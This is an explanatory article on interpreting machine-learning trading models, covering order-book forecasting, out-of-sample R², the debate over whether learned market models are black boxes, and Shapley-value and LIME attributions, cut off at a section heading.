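# Interpretability of machine-learning trading models

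## What a trading model forecasts and what it means to explain it

A trading model is a mathematical procedure that turns market data into a forecast, which a person or another program uses to decide what to buy or sell. In older models, a researcher chose the formula and estimated a few numbers in it. In machine learning, the researcher specifies much less of the formula and a computer fits the model to past data, so the result can hold thousands of fitted numbers. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model gets from its data to its forecast. A fund manager wants that understanding when deciding whether to keep relying on a model after a bad month. An economist wants it because a model that forecasts prices well may reflect something new about how markets work.

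### Returns, volatility and the next price change

The return on an asset is the percentage change in its price over some period, plus any dividend. A share that goes from 80.00 to 80.40 dollars has returned 0.5 per cent. Researchers often use the logarithm of the price ratio instead, because it is nearly the same number for small moves and can be added up over successive periods. Forecasts of returns over a month or a year mostly use company and economic figures that change slowly. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, forecast the American stock market from interest rates, inflation, and the ratios of dividends and earnings to prices, with some series reaching back to the 1870s.

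Volatility is the typical size of returns, usually measured as their standard deviation. A volatility forecast predicts how far a price is likely to move, but not in which direction. Even someone who cares only about returns needs one, because the sensible size of a bet depends on its risk. The hypothetical investor in Campbell and Thompson's calculations estimates volatility from the previous five years of monthly returns.

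At the other end of the time scale, some models forecast only the direction of the next price change, which may be a second or two away. Their raw material is the limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and it waits until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. The book lists all the waiting orders, sorted by price. Sirignano and Cont (2018), in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, illustrate it with this snapshot (prices in dollars):

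| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 80.03 | 200 |
| Sell | 80.02 | 0 |
| Sell (best ask) | 80.01 | 400 |
| Buy (best bid) | 80.00 | 1,100 |
| Buy | 79.99 | 1,000 |
| Buy | 79.98 | 500 |
| Buy | 79.97 | 50 |
| Buy | 79.96 | 400 |

The best ask, 80.01, is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, and the best bid, 80.00, is the highest at which anyone offers to buy. The spread is the gap between them, here one cent. The mid-price, 80.005, is halfway between them. Most studies treat the mid-price as "the price", although a buyer who wants to trade immediately pays the ask and a seller who does gets the bid.

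Only 400 shares are queued to sell and 1,100 to buy, so the sell queue will probably run out first and the price will probably rise. *Instantaneous order impact and high-frequency strategy optimization in limit order books* (2017) found that a simple rule using only the imbalance between the two queues predicted the direction correctly 85 per cent of the time when the imbalance was measured immediately before the price changed. But nobody knows in advance when the price will change, and once it had changed twice, the old measurement no longer helped predict the direction.

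Exchanges also record trades. Signed volume is the size of a trade, positive if a buyer started it and negative if a seller did, so a buyer who takes all 400 shares at 80.01 produces a signed volume of +400. A run of such trades is called the order flow. The lag of an input is the number of steps between it and the value the model forecasts. For a forecast of the return at the next trade, the latest trade has lag 1 and the one before it has lag 2.

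### From a linear formula to a neural network

The traditional way to combine these inputs is a linear vector autoregression, or VAR, which forecasts several series at once from their own past values. Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, fitted one to the trades of ten NASDAQ stocks. Its equation for the return is

$$r_t = a_1 r_{t-1} + \dots + a_{20}\, r_{t-20} + b_1 v_{t-1} + \dots + b_{20}\, v_{t-20} + u_t$$

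where $r$ is the return, $v$ the signed volume and $u$ whatever the formula leaves unaccounted for. The inputs reach back 20 lags. A second equation of the same form forecasts the signed volume. That makes 80 coefficients, and each has a plain meaning. The coefficient $b_1$, for instance, is the amount by which the forecast return rises for every extra unit of buying in the latest trade. The price of this clarity is rigidity: a trade ten times as large must have ten times the effect, whatever else is going on in the market.

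A neural network doesn't have that restriction. It takes weighted sums of the inputs, passes each sum through a fixed curve, takes weighted sums of the results, and repeats this through several layers. With enough units it can approximate a very wide range of relations, including effects that level off or depend on circumstances. Naviglio and Lillo's network has layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. It is tiny by current standards but still has roughly 8,900 fitted numbers for the same 40 inputs. Sirignano and Cont's larger networks have several hundred thousand.

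A model this flexible can overfit, meaning that it matches chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. The standard precaution is to test the model on data that was not used to fit it. Naviglio and Lillo trained on the first half of their June 2024 sample and tested on the second.

### How good is a good forecast?

The natural score for forecasts of direction is directional accuracy, the share of price changes whose direction the model predicted correctly. A coin flip scores 50 per cent. In Sirignano and Cont's tests on about 500 stocks, a neural network was five to ten percentage points more accurate than a linear model for most stocks.

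For forecasts of returns the usual score is the out-of-sample $R^2$, which Campbell and Thompson define as

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2}$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the model's forecast and $\bar r_t$ is a benchmark, in this case the average of all returns up to that date. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent and one that equals the benchmark scores zero. Scores below zero are common. A predictor with no forecasting power tends to score slightly below zero, because the regression has to estimate a coefficient for it and the estimate is never exactly zero.

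Scores on market data are low by the standards of other fields. At the scale of single trades, Naviglio and Lillo report between about 2 and 8 per cent for the VAR's return forecasts and between 3 and 12 per cent for the network's, with the network ahead on nine of the ten stocks. Scores for forecasts over a month are lower still. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu tried more than 900 predictors of individual stock returns. According to the summary in Mirova's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, a plain linear model using all of them overfitted, and its $R^2$ fell below zero. Penalising or condensing the predictors raised it to about 0.26 per cent, and decision trees and neural networks reached 0.33 to 0.40 per cent.

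If returns follow a bell curve around zero and the forecast has the right scale, a model with an $R^2$ of 5 per cent predicts the direction of returns correctly about 57 times in 100, and one with an $R^2$ of 0.4 per cent does so about 52 times in 100.

Whether 52 in 100 is worth having depends on what an investor earns without it, as measured by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. Campbell and Thompson put the monthly Sharpe ratio of American stocks since 1871 at 0.108, or about 1.2 per cent when squared. They compare two investors who both trade off average return against variance, only one of whom has a forecast. That investor holds more stock when the outlook is good and less when it is poor, and the proportional gain in average return is roughly $R^2$ divided by the squared Sharpe ratio. One of their predictors,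 company earnings smoothed over ten years relative to prices, had a monthly out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.43 per cent. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a gain in average return of about 36 per cent. Some of that gain is compensation for extra risk, and the calculation ignores trading costs, but it shows why people in finance take an $R^2$ of half a per cent seriously. A very high $R^2$ should worry them more, because it would imply implausibly large profits.

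An $R^2$ of 3 to 12 per cent at the scale of single trades does not establish that the forecasts are profitable. In the snapshot above, anyone who buys at the ask and sells at the bid loses a cent a share, so a correct forecast that the mid-price will rise by half a cent earns nothing for a trader who has to cross the spread both ways.

The weak signals that keep the scores low are also hard to tell from luck. Over 20 years of monthly data, or 240 observations, two unrelated series will typically show a correlation of around 0.065 in one direction or the other by chance. A genuine predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.43 per cent has a correlation of 0.066, and it would take nearly 80 years of data for that to be two standard errors from zero. Researchers also rarely stop at one predictor. If they test 20 independent, worthless predictors at the customary 5 per cent significance level, there is a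 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

Welch and Goyal, in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, reexamined the variables academics had proposed for forecasting the stock market and found that most had done poorly for 30 years, both on the data used to fit them and on new data. Campbell and Thompson, responding to an earlier version of that argument, got better results, but only with restrictions from economic theory, such as never forecasting that stocks will return less than safe assets. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* describes newer predictors as continuing to perform poorly out of sample.

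*Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (Lommers, El Harzli and Kim, 2021) gives reasons to expect this. Competition removes signals, because investors who find a pattern trade on it until it fades. Markets also change, so old data may describe relations that no longer hold, and there is only one history to learn from. The order book seems to be a partial exception. It supplies millions of observations, and Sirignano and Cont found that a network trained on data up to May 2015 was still about as accurate in early 2017, on stocks it had not been trained on.

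### Fitting a move and forecasting it

Some studies of the order book report an $R^2$ of 65 per cent or more, much higher than the figures above, because they relate price changes to activity in the same interval instead of forecasting them. Suppose that in the ten seconds after the snapshot a single buyer takes the 400 shares at 80.01 and nothing else happens. Nobody is offering shares at 80.02, so the best ask becomes 80.03 and the mid-price rises from 80.005 to 80.015. A researcher who later compares the signed volume of those ten seconds (+400) with the price change over the same ten seconds (+1 cent) will find a close relation, much of it simple arithmetic. A trader could not use this same-interval fit to forecast the price change, because the signed volume is not known at the start of the ten seconds.

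*The price impact of order book events* (Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov, 2010) gives the classic same-interval fit. Its variable, order flow imbalance, rises when buy orders arrive at the best bid or sell orders disappear from the best ask, and falls in the opposite cases. In an idealised book with $D$ shares at every price, the mid-price must move by the imbalance divided by $2D$, in ticks of one cent. Real books are messier, but across 50 American stocks in April 2010, a straight-line fit between the imbalance and the price change over the same ten seconds had an average $R^2$ of 65 per cent. Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov worry that the fit is partly a tautology, since some of the events in the imbalance are the price changes. When they removed those events for a subsample of stocks, the $R^2$ dropped to between 35 and 60 per cent, which is still substantial.

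*Cross-Impact of Order Flow Imbalance in Equity Markets* (2021) used order flow both to explain returns within the same minute and to forecast returns in the following minute. Order flow accounted for 65 to 84 per cent of the variation in same-minute returns, but every $R^2$ for the following minute was negative. Both sets of figures are out-of-sample, so an out-of-sample figure does not necessarily measure a forecast.

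A forecast with a negative $R^2$ can still make money, as the same paper points out. Imagine a price that always moves one cent up or down, and a model that always forecasts a full one-cent move and is right 55 per cent of the time. Each wrong forecast is off by two cents, which brings the model's $R^2$ against a benchmark of "no change" down to minus 80 per cent. Trading on the forecasts would still gain a tenth of a cent per share on average, before costs.

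A close same-interval fit also does not establish what moved the price. Buying pushes prices up, but a rising price can also attract buyers within the same few seconds. *Returns and Order Flow Imbalances* (2025) therefore uses one equation for the effect of order flow on returns and another for the feedback from returns to order flow, because a single line fitted to the data blends the two. Naviglio and Lillo leave the current trade out of the forecasting model and estimate its immediate effect separately, from the part of the trade that past data could not predict.

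### Readable models and explained ones

The VAR above is a readable model because anyone can explain its forecasts by following its formula term by term. The network is a black box in the usual sense. Anyone with access can list its inputs, its outputs and all 8,900 numbers in between, and still be unable to explain in understandable terms how it turns the inputs into the outputs. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also applies the term to models that are merely proprietary, but secrecy is a different problem, since the owner of a secret formula can read it.

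One response to a black box is to use a readable model instead, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges wherever mistakes are serious. CFA Institute's *Machine Learning* (2021), an opinion piece whose author builds readable stock-selection models, makes a similar case for investing. The other response is to keep the black box and use a second method to derive an after-the-fact explanation from the trained model. Shapley values, which divide a forecast into contributions from its inputs, are the best-known example. An after-the-fact explanation needs its own tests because it can be wrong about the model it describes, a risk that doesn't arise when the model itself is readable.

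It is often unclear what such an explanation should explain. Suppose a network uses the snapshot above to forecast a price rise, and a trading desk buys 400 shares at 80.01 and sells them a minute later at 79.99, losing eight dollars. Someone who demands an explanation could be asking any of three questions.

The first kind of explanation is about what the model computes. An example is the claim that a forecast came mainly from the 1,100 shares waiting at the best bid. This claim is only about the network, and one can probe it by changing the 1,100 to 300 and running the network again. It can be true even if the model's forecasts are useless.

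What moves the market is a further question. Long queues of buyers may precede price rises because they hold the price up, or because traders who already expect a rise join the queue. Rerunning the network cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Naviglio and Lillo therefore warn that their Shapley values describe the model and are not causal effects. Lommers and colleagues note that economists have developed research designs specifically for causal questions, while most machine-learning methods do little to address such questions.

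The forecast only partly explains why this particular trade happened and why it lost money. The desk also had a rule for how strong a forecast must be before it buys, a limit on how much it may hold, and a price that it paid. The loss may need little explanation, since a model that predicts the direction correctly 57 times in 100 is wrong the other 43. The desk lost two cents a share. It lost one because the best bid fell from 80.00 to 79.99, and the other because it bought at the ask and sold at the bid, a cost it would have paid even if the price had not moved.

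## The argument that learned market models cannot be understood

Calling a model a black box may mean only that nobody has explained it yet. Critics of machine learning in finance often mean something stronger, namely that nobody could. In CFA Institute's opinion piece, for instance, the processes inside a black box "can only be guessed at". Few critics write the argument out in full, but the reasons they give add up to five premises:

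1. The individual numbers inside a learned model have no meaning of their own.
2. The effects of its inputs are nonlinear and depend on one another.
3. The signal in market data is so weak that many different models forecast about equally well, and they suggest different reasons for the same forecast.
4. Markets change, so an explanation of a model fitted last year may not hold this year.
5. No accepted theory says what a correct explanation would look like.

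### A network for the order book

Sirignano and Cont's network, circulated in 2018 and published in 2019, is old now, but it is a good case for testing these premises. They had a record of every order, cancellation and trade in about 1,000 NASDAQ stocks, and they trained the network on data from January 2014 to May 2015 to forecast whether the next change in the mid-price would be up or down.

The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a type that carries a memory from one step to the next. At each price change it computes

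$$(Y_t, h_t) = f(X_t, h_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where $X_t$ is the current order book, $h_{t-1}$ the memory left by earlier steps, $Y_t$ the probabilities of a rise and a fall, and $\theta$ the fitted numbers. The memory is just another list of numbers, and training determines what goes into it. There are three LSTM layers and one ordinary layer, with 50 units each in the standard version and 150 in the large one. The memory was useful. Accuracy was higher with a history of 5,000 price changes, which is more than two hours of trading on average, than with a history of 100.

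According to *An Empirical Analysis on Financial Markets* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023), Sirignano and Cont reported accuracy of 57 to 67 per cent for linear models and 65 to 75 per cent for the network. Sirignano and Cont also found that pooling stocks improved accuracy. For each of 25 stocks, a network trained only on 464 other stocks was more accurate than one trained on that stock alone, by 1.45 percentage points on average.

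They also tried to find out what the network relied on, by computing how sensitive its forecasts were to the number of shares waiting at each level of the book. Li and colleagues report these results:

| Level of the book | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Best bid and best ask | 1.7% |
| Second level | 0.4% |
| Third level | 0.2% |
| Fourth level | 0.2% |
| Fifth to tenth levels together | 0.4% |

The best quotes matter about four times as much as the next level, and each level from the fifth down matters very little. In the earlier snapshot, the 1,100 shares at 80.00 would therefore usually count for much more than the 1,000 shares at 79.99. This is real information about the model, and it should reassure anyone who feared that the network depended on some oddity deep in the order book.

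But the table can't explain the network's advantage over linear models, which most needs explaining, because a linear model could also put most of its weight on the best quotes. The table also doesn't cover the two hours of history. Nobody needs a network even to find that deeper levels carry some information. In *Multi-Level Order-Flow Imbalance in a Limit Order Book*, Xu, Gould and Howison (2019) fitted a linear relation between order flow and price changes in the same interval, and the out-of-sample fit improved with every level they added for all six of their stocks.

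The sensitivities also don't establish what moves prices. In the 2018 draft, Sirignano and Cont reported evidence of a universal "price formation mechanism". In the abstract of the journal version, they described a universal "relation" between past order flow and the direction of price moves, which is closer to what a forecasting test can support.

### Numbers without meanings

The premise about individual numbers is provably true of neural networks. Swapping any two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, reorders the list of fitted numbers but leaves every forecast the same. A layer of 50 units has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ such orderings. In the ordinary layer of Sirignano and Cont's network, doubling all the numbers that feed into a unit and halving those that lead out of it also leaves every forecast the same. So the size of one of these numbers, taken alone, cannot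 be a fact about how the network forecasts.

The linear VAR has no such freedom, since its coefficient $b_1$ normally has one best-fitting value. That value is still slightly harder to interpret than it looks, because $b_1$ is the effect of the latest trade with the other 39 inputs held fixed. Buying tends to come in runs, so the other inputs seldom stay fixed, and when inputs move closely together, the data barely determine how much of the effect to attribute to each.

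A researcher can understand part of the network without interpreting its individual numbers, by studying how its forecasts respond to its inputs. Sirignano and Cont, for example, plotted the network's predicted probability of a price fall against the sizes of the two queues at the best quotes. A fall was more likely when the sell queue was longer, and the probability was about the same wherever the two queues were equally long relative to their side of the book.

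### Effects that depend on one another

Nonlinear effects that depend on one another are harder to describe than the effects in a linear formula, but some are still very easy. Suppose the queues at the best bid and best ask grow and shrink at random, equally fast and independently of each other. The probability that the sell queue runs out first, so that the price rises, is then approximately

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{shares at the bid}}{\text{shares at the ask}}\right)$$

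With 1,100 shares at the bid and 400 at the ask, the model gives a probability of 78 per cent. Adding 300 shares to the sell queue lowers it to 64 per cent, a fall of 14 points. With only 100 shares at the bid, the same addition lowers it from 16 to 9 per cent, a fall of 7 points. The model can be written on one line, even though the effect of each queue depends on the other and the probability is not linear in either.

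A model that leaves out interactions between variables can be easy to read but wrong. Mathematical Investor's *The “Master of the Robots” on machine learning in finance* (2019) retells an example from Marcos López de Prado, a quantitative investor and academic, about deaths among the Titanic's passengers. A standard regression on age, sex and class predicted the deaths badly, because men in second class died at a much higher rate than their sex or class alone would suggest. A classification tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, did much better, and a small tree is also easy to read.

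The difficulty comes from the number of possible interactions among inputs. Forty inputs form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and a network with a memory of thousands of steps has vastly more combinations. Whether a person can understand such a model depends on how many of those interactions noticeably affect its forecasts. If a handful account for most of its advantage over a linear model, a researcher can write them down, but if the advantage is spread over thousands of tiny interactions, an accurate description will be too long for anybody to follow. The argument's premise doesn't establish which is true of a given network.

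### Many models that forecast equally well

When a signal is strong, good forecasts have to resemble each other. If two forecasts on the right scale have the same $R^2$, the correlation between them must be at least $2R^2 - 1$. For an $R^2$ of 90 per cent that is 0.8, so the two models will mostly agree. For the 0.43 per cent that Campbell and Thompson found for smoothed earnings, it is −0.99, which is hardly a constraint. Forecasts that opposed each other that strongly are not realistic, since a trader could combine them into a nearly perfect one. But two equally good forecasts could easily be unrelated, since combining them would raise the $R^2$ only to a plausible 0.86 per cent. One might rest on interest rates and the other on company earnings. An investor who examined why each model predicted high returns would then find two different reasons, and both could be correct explanations of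 their own models.

Order-book data give higher scores and far more observations, which makes models easier to rank, but near-ties still occur. Li and colleagues compared two models of the price of Bitcoin in dollars. One was an LSTM in the style of Sirignano and Cont, trained on 12 hours of order-book snapshots. The other needed no training, treated orders as moving particles and computed their momentum. For price changes one second ahead, the LSTM predicted the direction correctly 60.12 per cent of the time and the particle model 60.25 per cent. The test hour contained only about 3,300 snapshots, so each figure has a standard error of nearly a percentage point, which is too large to tell which model was better. At ten seconds, they report that the particle model was well ahead. The one-second scores alone give no basis for preferring an explanation in terms of momentum to one in terms of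 whatever the LSTM had learned.

The premise that many different models can be equally good casts doubt on any attempt to infer a theory of the market from a single model. It is less of an obstacle to finding an understandable model and may even help, since a large set of equally good models is more likely to include a simple one. Rudin has made this argument in favour of readable models.

Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, describe a case from option trading, where the task is to limit risk rather than forecast a price. A trader who has sold an option can offset the risk with a holding in the underlying asset, and the standard Black–Scholes formula gives the size of that holding. Johannes Ruf and Weiguan Wang tested a rule that multiplies that size by 0.9 for options to buy and by 1.1 for options to sell. With daily adjustments, the rule beat 14 of 16 competing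 models, including all the neural networks trained on past examples. With adjustments every two days, it beat all of them. The tests covered a single period and ignored trading costs, so they don't show that the rule would do best on a real trading desk. Cohen and colleagues still give sensible advice when they recommend using a simple benchmark if it performs about as well as a network, because people can explain the benchmark.

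### Markets that change

An explanation of what a model computes remains correct as long as the model does not change. Given the same order book and history, Sirignano and Cont's network produced the same forecast in 2017 as in 2015, for the same reasons. If a model stops being useful in the market, its owner retrains it, and the retrained model needs a new explanation.

How quickly this happens depends on what the model forecasts. Sirignano and Cont found that their network was still accurate in 2017. They also compared training on all 19 months of data with training on only the most recent months. Training on the full history was better than training on one month by 7.2 percentage points, on three months by 3.7 and on six months by 1.6. If old data had been seriously misleading, the shorter periods should have done better. This is weaker evidence than the 2017 test, because the benefit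 of a larger sample can outweigh the harm from a moderate change in the market.

Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, write that markets in general react to what people do in them and "don't follow universal laws", citing the growth of high-frequency trading as an example. *Deep limit order book forecasting*, a later study of NASDAQ stocks, also qualifies the word "universal", since it found that deep networks' performance depends on how a stock trades.

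Patterns in monthly returns are more vulnerable to being traded away. Lommers and colleagues cite research by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, who found that the profits from known return patterns tend to shrink after academics publish them. Publicly explaining why a model of monthly returns makes money could therefore reduce its profits, because other people could trade on the same patterns.

Cohen and colleagues say that these risks are "not particular to machine learning", but that a learned model is more exposed to them than a handcrafted one because more of its content comes from the data.

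### No agreed right answer

A person can check an explanation of an image classifier's output by seeing whether the pixels it picks out belong to, say, the cat in the photograph. Explanations of a trading model can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell from a table of interest rates and company earnings what next month's return should be, let alone why.

The usual substitute is expert judgement. *DeepLOB* (2018), which presents another order-book network, proposes accepting or rejecting a forecast by comparing the relations behind it with what people already know about the field. That should catch nonsense, such as a model that treats a stock's ticker symbol as a reason to buy. But it also favours explanations that people already believe, so an economist who hopes to learn something new from a model would have to throw out the surprising results.

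The premise goes too far for the top of the order book, where there is some theory to compare with. Before Sirignano and Cont trained their network, researchers had derived formulas like the one above from assumptions about how queues grow and shrink. The network's curve for the two best queues had the general features these formulas predict, including not being a straight line. Sirignano and Cont point out that the derivations depend on statistical assumptions that may be false, so agreement between the formulas and the network is more informative than either alone. There is no comparable formula for the influence of the previous two hours of trading. Economists have many theories of monthly stock returns but disagree about them.

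### Using the machine to find a theory

López de Prado rejects the argument's conclusion. *The Myth and Reality of Financial Machine Learning* (López de Prado, 2018) lists the black box among the myths about the field, and *Machine Learning for Asset Managers* (López de Prado, 2020) states that machine learning "is not a black box". On this view, the opacity comes from how investors use the algorithm, not from the algorithm itself. Investors who ask only for forecasts get a black box, but they could instead ask which variables carry the information, use the answer to build a theory, and then trade on the theory.

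López de Prado does not defend trading on forecasts that nobody understands. According to Mathematical Investor's *Two news reports cite work by Marcos Lopez de Prado* (2019), he argued in the *Financial Times* that the black-box approach of companies such as Amazon and Netflix suits finance poorly, and that investors should look for causes, as scientists do. He told *Time* magazine that after finding a new theory, "you throw the machine away" (Clark, *How Machines Are Taking Over the World's Stock Markets*, 2020).

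That is good advice for research, but it doesn't answer the original complaint, because if the investor discards the network, nobody ever has to understand it. It is also a long way from identifying important variables to having a theory. The depth sensitivities show that the best quotes matter most, which is useful but is not yet a theory of prices. Near-ties between models are also a bigger problem for López de Prado's researcher than for an ordinary forecaster, who can average ten equally good models. The researcher has to decide which of them, if any, points to the right theory.

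### Testing instead of understanding

Other people accept that the model is opaque but deny that it matters. WatersTechnology's *Lighting Up the Black Box* repeats a story that the term "black box" comes from Second World War pilots, who relied on navigational equipment without knowing how it worked. Some investors treat their models the same way. *Big Data and Machine Learning in Quantitative Investment* describes circles that regard the lack of a conceptual framework as a strength because it keeps out human bias.

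WatersTechnology reports that many quantitative investors disagree and think they must be able to interpret a model to use it. More recently, *Interpretability of Financial Machine Learning Models*, by de la Borbolla Monge, O'Connor and colleagues, says hedge funds and trading firms struggle to reconcile strict risk management with models when they cannot tell which inputs are responsible for the results. It adds that asset managers need economic reasons to keep their clients' trust, and a good test score does not provide them.

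The pilots had an advantage over most investors because their equipment worked the same way on every flight and they soon found out if it was wrong. Order-book forecasting is fairly similar, since three months of data contain millions of price changes. If the only question is whether the network predicts direction better than a coin flip, people can be sure of the answer without understanding the network.

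With monthly returns, testing is much weaker, because a researcher who tries enough worthless predictors will find one that passes by luck. *Feature Importance*, a chapter of López de Prado's textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, warns that the more someone adjusts a strategy and retests it on the same history, the more likely they are to get such a false result. Having a reason to expect a pattern before looking at the data gives some protection, but an opaque model doesn't supply that reason.

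Even a very large test can miss what a trader most needs to know. *Deep limit order book forecasting* found that accurate forecasts do not necessarily give signals that traders can act on. Cohen and colleagues warn that a model can score well overall by doing well in calm markets, which make up most of the data, and still fail in a turbulent one. Even a partial explanation of the model can help with this problem. A trader who knows that a model depends heavily on the queues at the best quotes has a reason to distrust it on a day when those queues keep vanishing, before the losses show up in any score.

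### The same premises applied to a linear model

The distinction between learned models and ordinary statistics is not sharp. Hoepner (2021) observes that many econometric regressions count as machine learning. Several of the argument's premises also apply to Naviglio and Lillo's VAR, one of the most readable models in the field.

The VAR's coefficients have meanings, so the premise about meaningless numbers does not apply to it. That premise applies to neural networks and other large learned models, such as collections of hundreds of decision trees. The VAR also has no interactions. Simple models can have them, as the one-line queue formula does, but networks can contain far more than a person can keep track of.

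The remaining three premises concern markets, and they apply to linear models too. A VAR with different lags or variables might forecast about as well while giving weight to different inputs. Coefficients fitted to trades from June 2024 may not suit the trades of a later year. No accepted theory predicts whether a purchase seven trades ago should raise or lower the next return, or by how much. A fund that replaces its network with a regression can show a client exactly how it calculated each forecast, but it will still need evidence from outside the model to explain why the pattern should continue.

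## Dividing a forecast among its inputs

A linear model's forecast is the sum of contributions from its inputs. In Naviglio and Lillo's VAR, each of the 40 inputs contributes its coefficient times its value. A neural network's forecast does not come with such a breakdown, so attribution methods construct one after training by giving each input a positive or negative share of one particular forecast. One such method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

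### Adding inputs one at a time

Suppose a model forecasts the next return, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent), from two facts: whether there is buying pressure and whether the price has already moved. These forecasts are a toy version of a pattern in Naviglio and Lillo's network:

| | No earlier price move | Earlier price move |
|---|---|---|
| No buying pressure | 0 | 0 |
| Buying pressure | 4 | 1 |

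Both inputs are currently present, so the forecast is 1. To divide it, we start with neither input and add them one at a time. If buying pressure comes first, it raises the forecast from 0 to 4, and the price move then lowers it to 1, a change of −3. If the price move comes first, it changes nothing, and buying pressure then raises the forecast from 0 to 1. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each input's changes across the two. Buying pressure gets (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the price move gets (−3 + 0)/2 = −1.5, which add up to the forecast of 1.

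With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. For input $j$ out of $n$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a set of inputs that does not include $j$, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in it, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when the model has only those inputs. The bracket is the change in the forecast from adding $j$ to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$. In the example both fractions are one half.

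The mathematical argument for this formula is that only it divides the whole total while meeting three conditions: inputs that always have the same effect get the same share; an input that never changes the forecast gets nothing; and if one model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. The third condition is useful for a model that adds up hundreds of decision trees, but it is less obvious that an explanation needs it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that game theorists themselves have called this condition "mathematically convenient". They argue that Shapley values make intuitive sense for models whose inputs have separate effects, and much less sense for other models.

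### What the shares leave out

The toy model is one of those others. In the table, an earlier price move has no effect on its own, but it lowers the forecast by 3 when there is buying pressure. Anyone who sees only 2.5 and −1.5 will miss this dependence and conclude that an earlier price move counts against the asset.

*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) gives the standard measure of such an interaction. It is the result with both inputs, minus the result with each alone, plus the result with neither, which here is 1 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −3. The Shapley formula adds half of this to each input's own effect. Buying pressure therefore gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the price move gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, all of which comes from the interaction.

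Nobody can reconstruct the table from the shares, either. A model with no interaction, in which buying pressure always adds 2.5 and a price move always subtracts 1.5, gives the same shares for this forecast. Someone relying on the shares alone would expect a forecast of 2.5 when there is buying pressure and the price has not moved, but the real model forecasts 4.

Kumar and colleagues give the more extreme case of a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, they always get equal shares, so inputs of 10 and 0.1 each get half the credit for a forecast of 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a related result for functions of yes-or-no inputs. It calls an input irrelevant if no minimal rule for the output includes it, and shows that an irrelevant input can get a larger share than a relevant one.

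Reporting the interactions alongside the shares would help, although a model with 18 inputs has 153 pairs to report. Interactions do not always matter much. When Liang and colleagues divided the Sharpe ratios of two portfolios among 18 inputs, the inputs' separate effects had a correlation above 0.94 with their full Shapley values.

### What it means to leave an input out

In the toy model, "no buying pressure" is a real state of the market. A trained network, however, cannot run without a value for each of its 40 inputs, so leaving one out means replacing its value with another. The replacement can be a fixed neutral value, such as the input's average. More often, the software draws replacements from a background sample of past observations, runs the model on each, and averages the results.

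When every input is left out, the result is the average forecast over the background sample. The shares account for the difference between this baseline and the forecast, so the choice of background can change them completely. In a linear model, as Naviglio and Lillo note, an input's share is its coefficient times its deviation from the background average. Suppose the coefficient on the latest trade is 0.01 basis points per share of stock and somebody has just bought 400 shares. The trade gets +4 basis points if buying and selling balance in the background, but −1 if the background is an hour of heavy buying with an average trade of +500 shares. Both figures are correct, because each explains the forecast relative to a different baseline.

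Forty inputs have about 1.1 trillion subsets, so a computer that evaluated a million subsets a second would need nearly 13 days to explain one forecast, even with a single background observation. Naviglio and Lillo therefore use DeepExplainer, an approximation for neural networks. It compares the network's output on the actual inputs with its output on background inputs, then works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed into it. Other programs use a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to calculate the shares quickly without sampling, which is one reason tree models are so common in this research.

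### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, takes a different route, which Demirbaga and Xu (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe alongside SHAP. It makes many altered copies of the inputs behind one forecast, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

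$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ is the error of $g$ in imitating the black box $f$, $\pi_x$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance from the original inputs $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The result is a surrogate model for one small neighbourhood, and its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME's coefficients depend on the size of that neighbourhood. If LIME gives almost all the weight in the toy model to the forecast itself and the two cases that differ from it in one input, the coefficients are +1 for buying pressure and −3 for the price move, because removing buying pressure lowers the forecast from 1 to 0 and removing the price move raises it from 1 to 4. If all four cases count equally, the coefficients are 2.5 and −1.5, the same as the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this kind of fit always reproduce the Shapley values, and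 the method that uses them is called Kernel SHAP. But +1 and −3 are arguably more useful to a trader who wants to know how this forecast would change if one input changed.

### Inputs that move together

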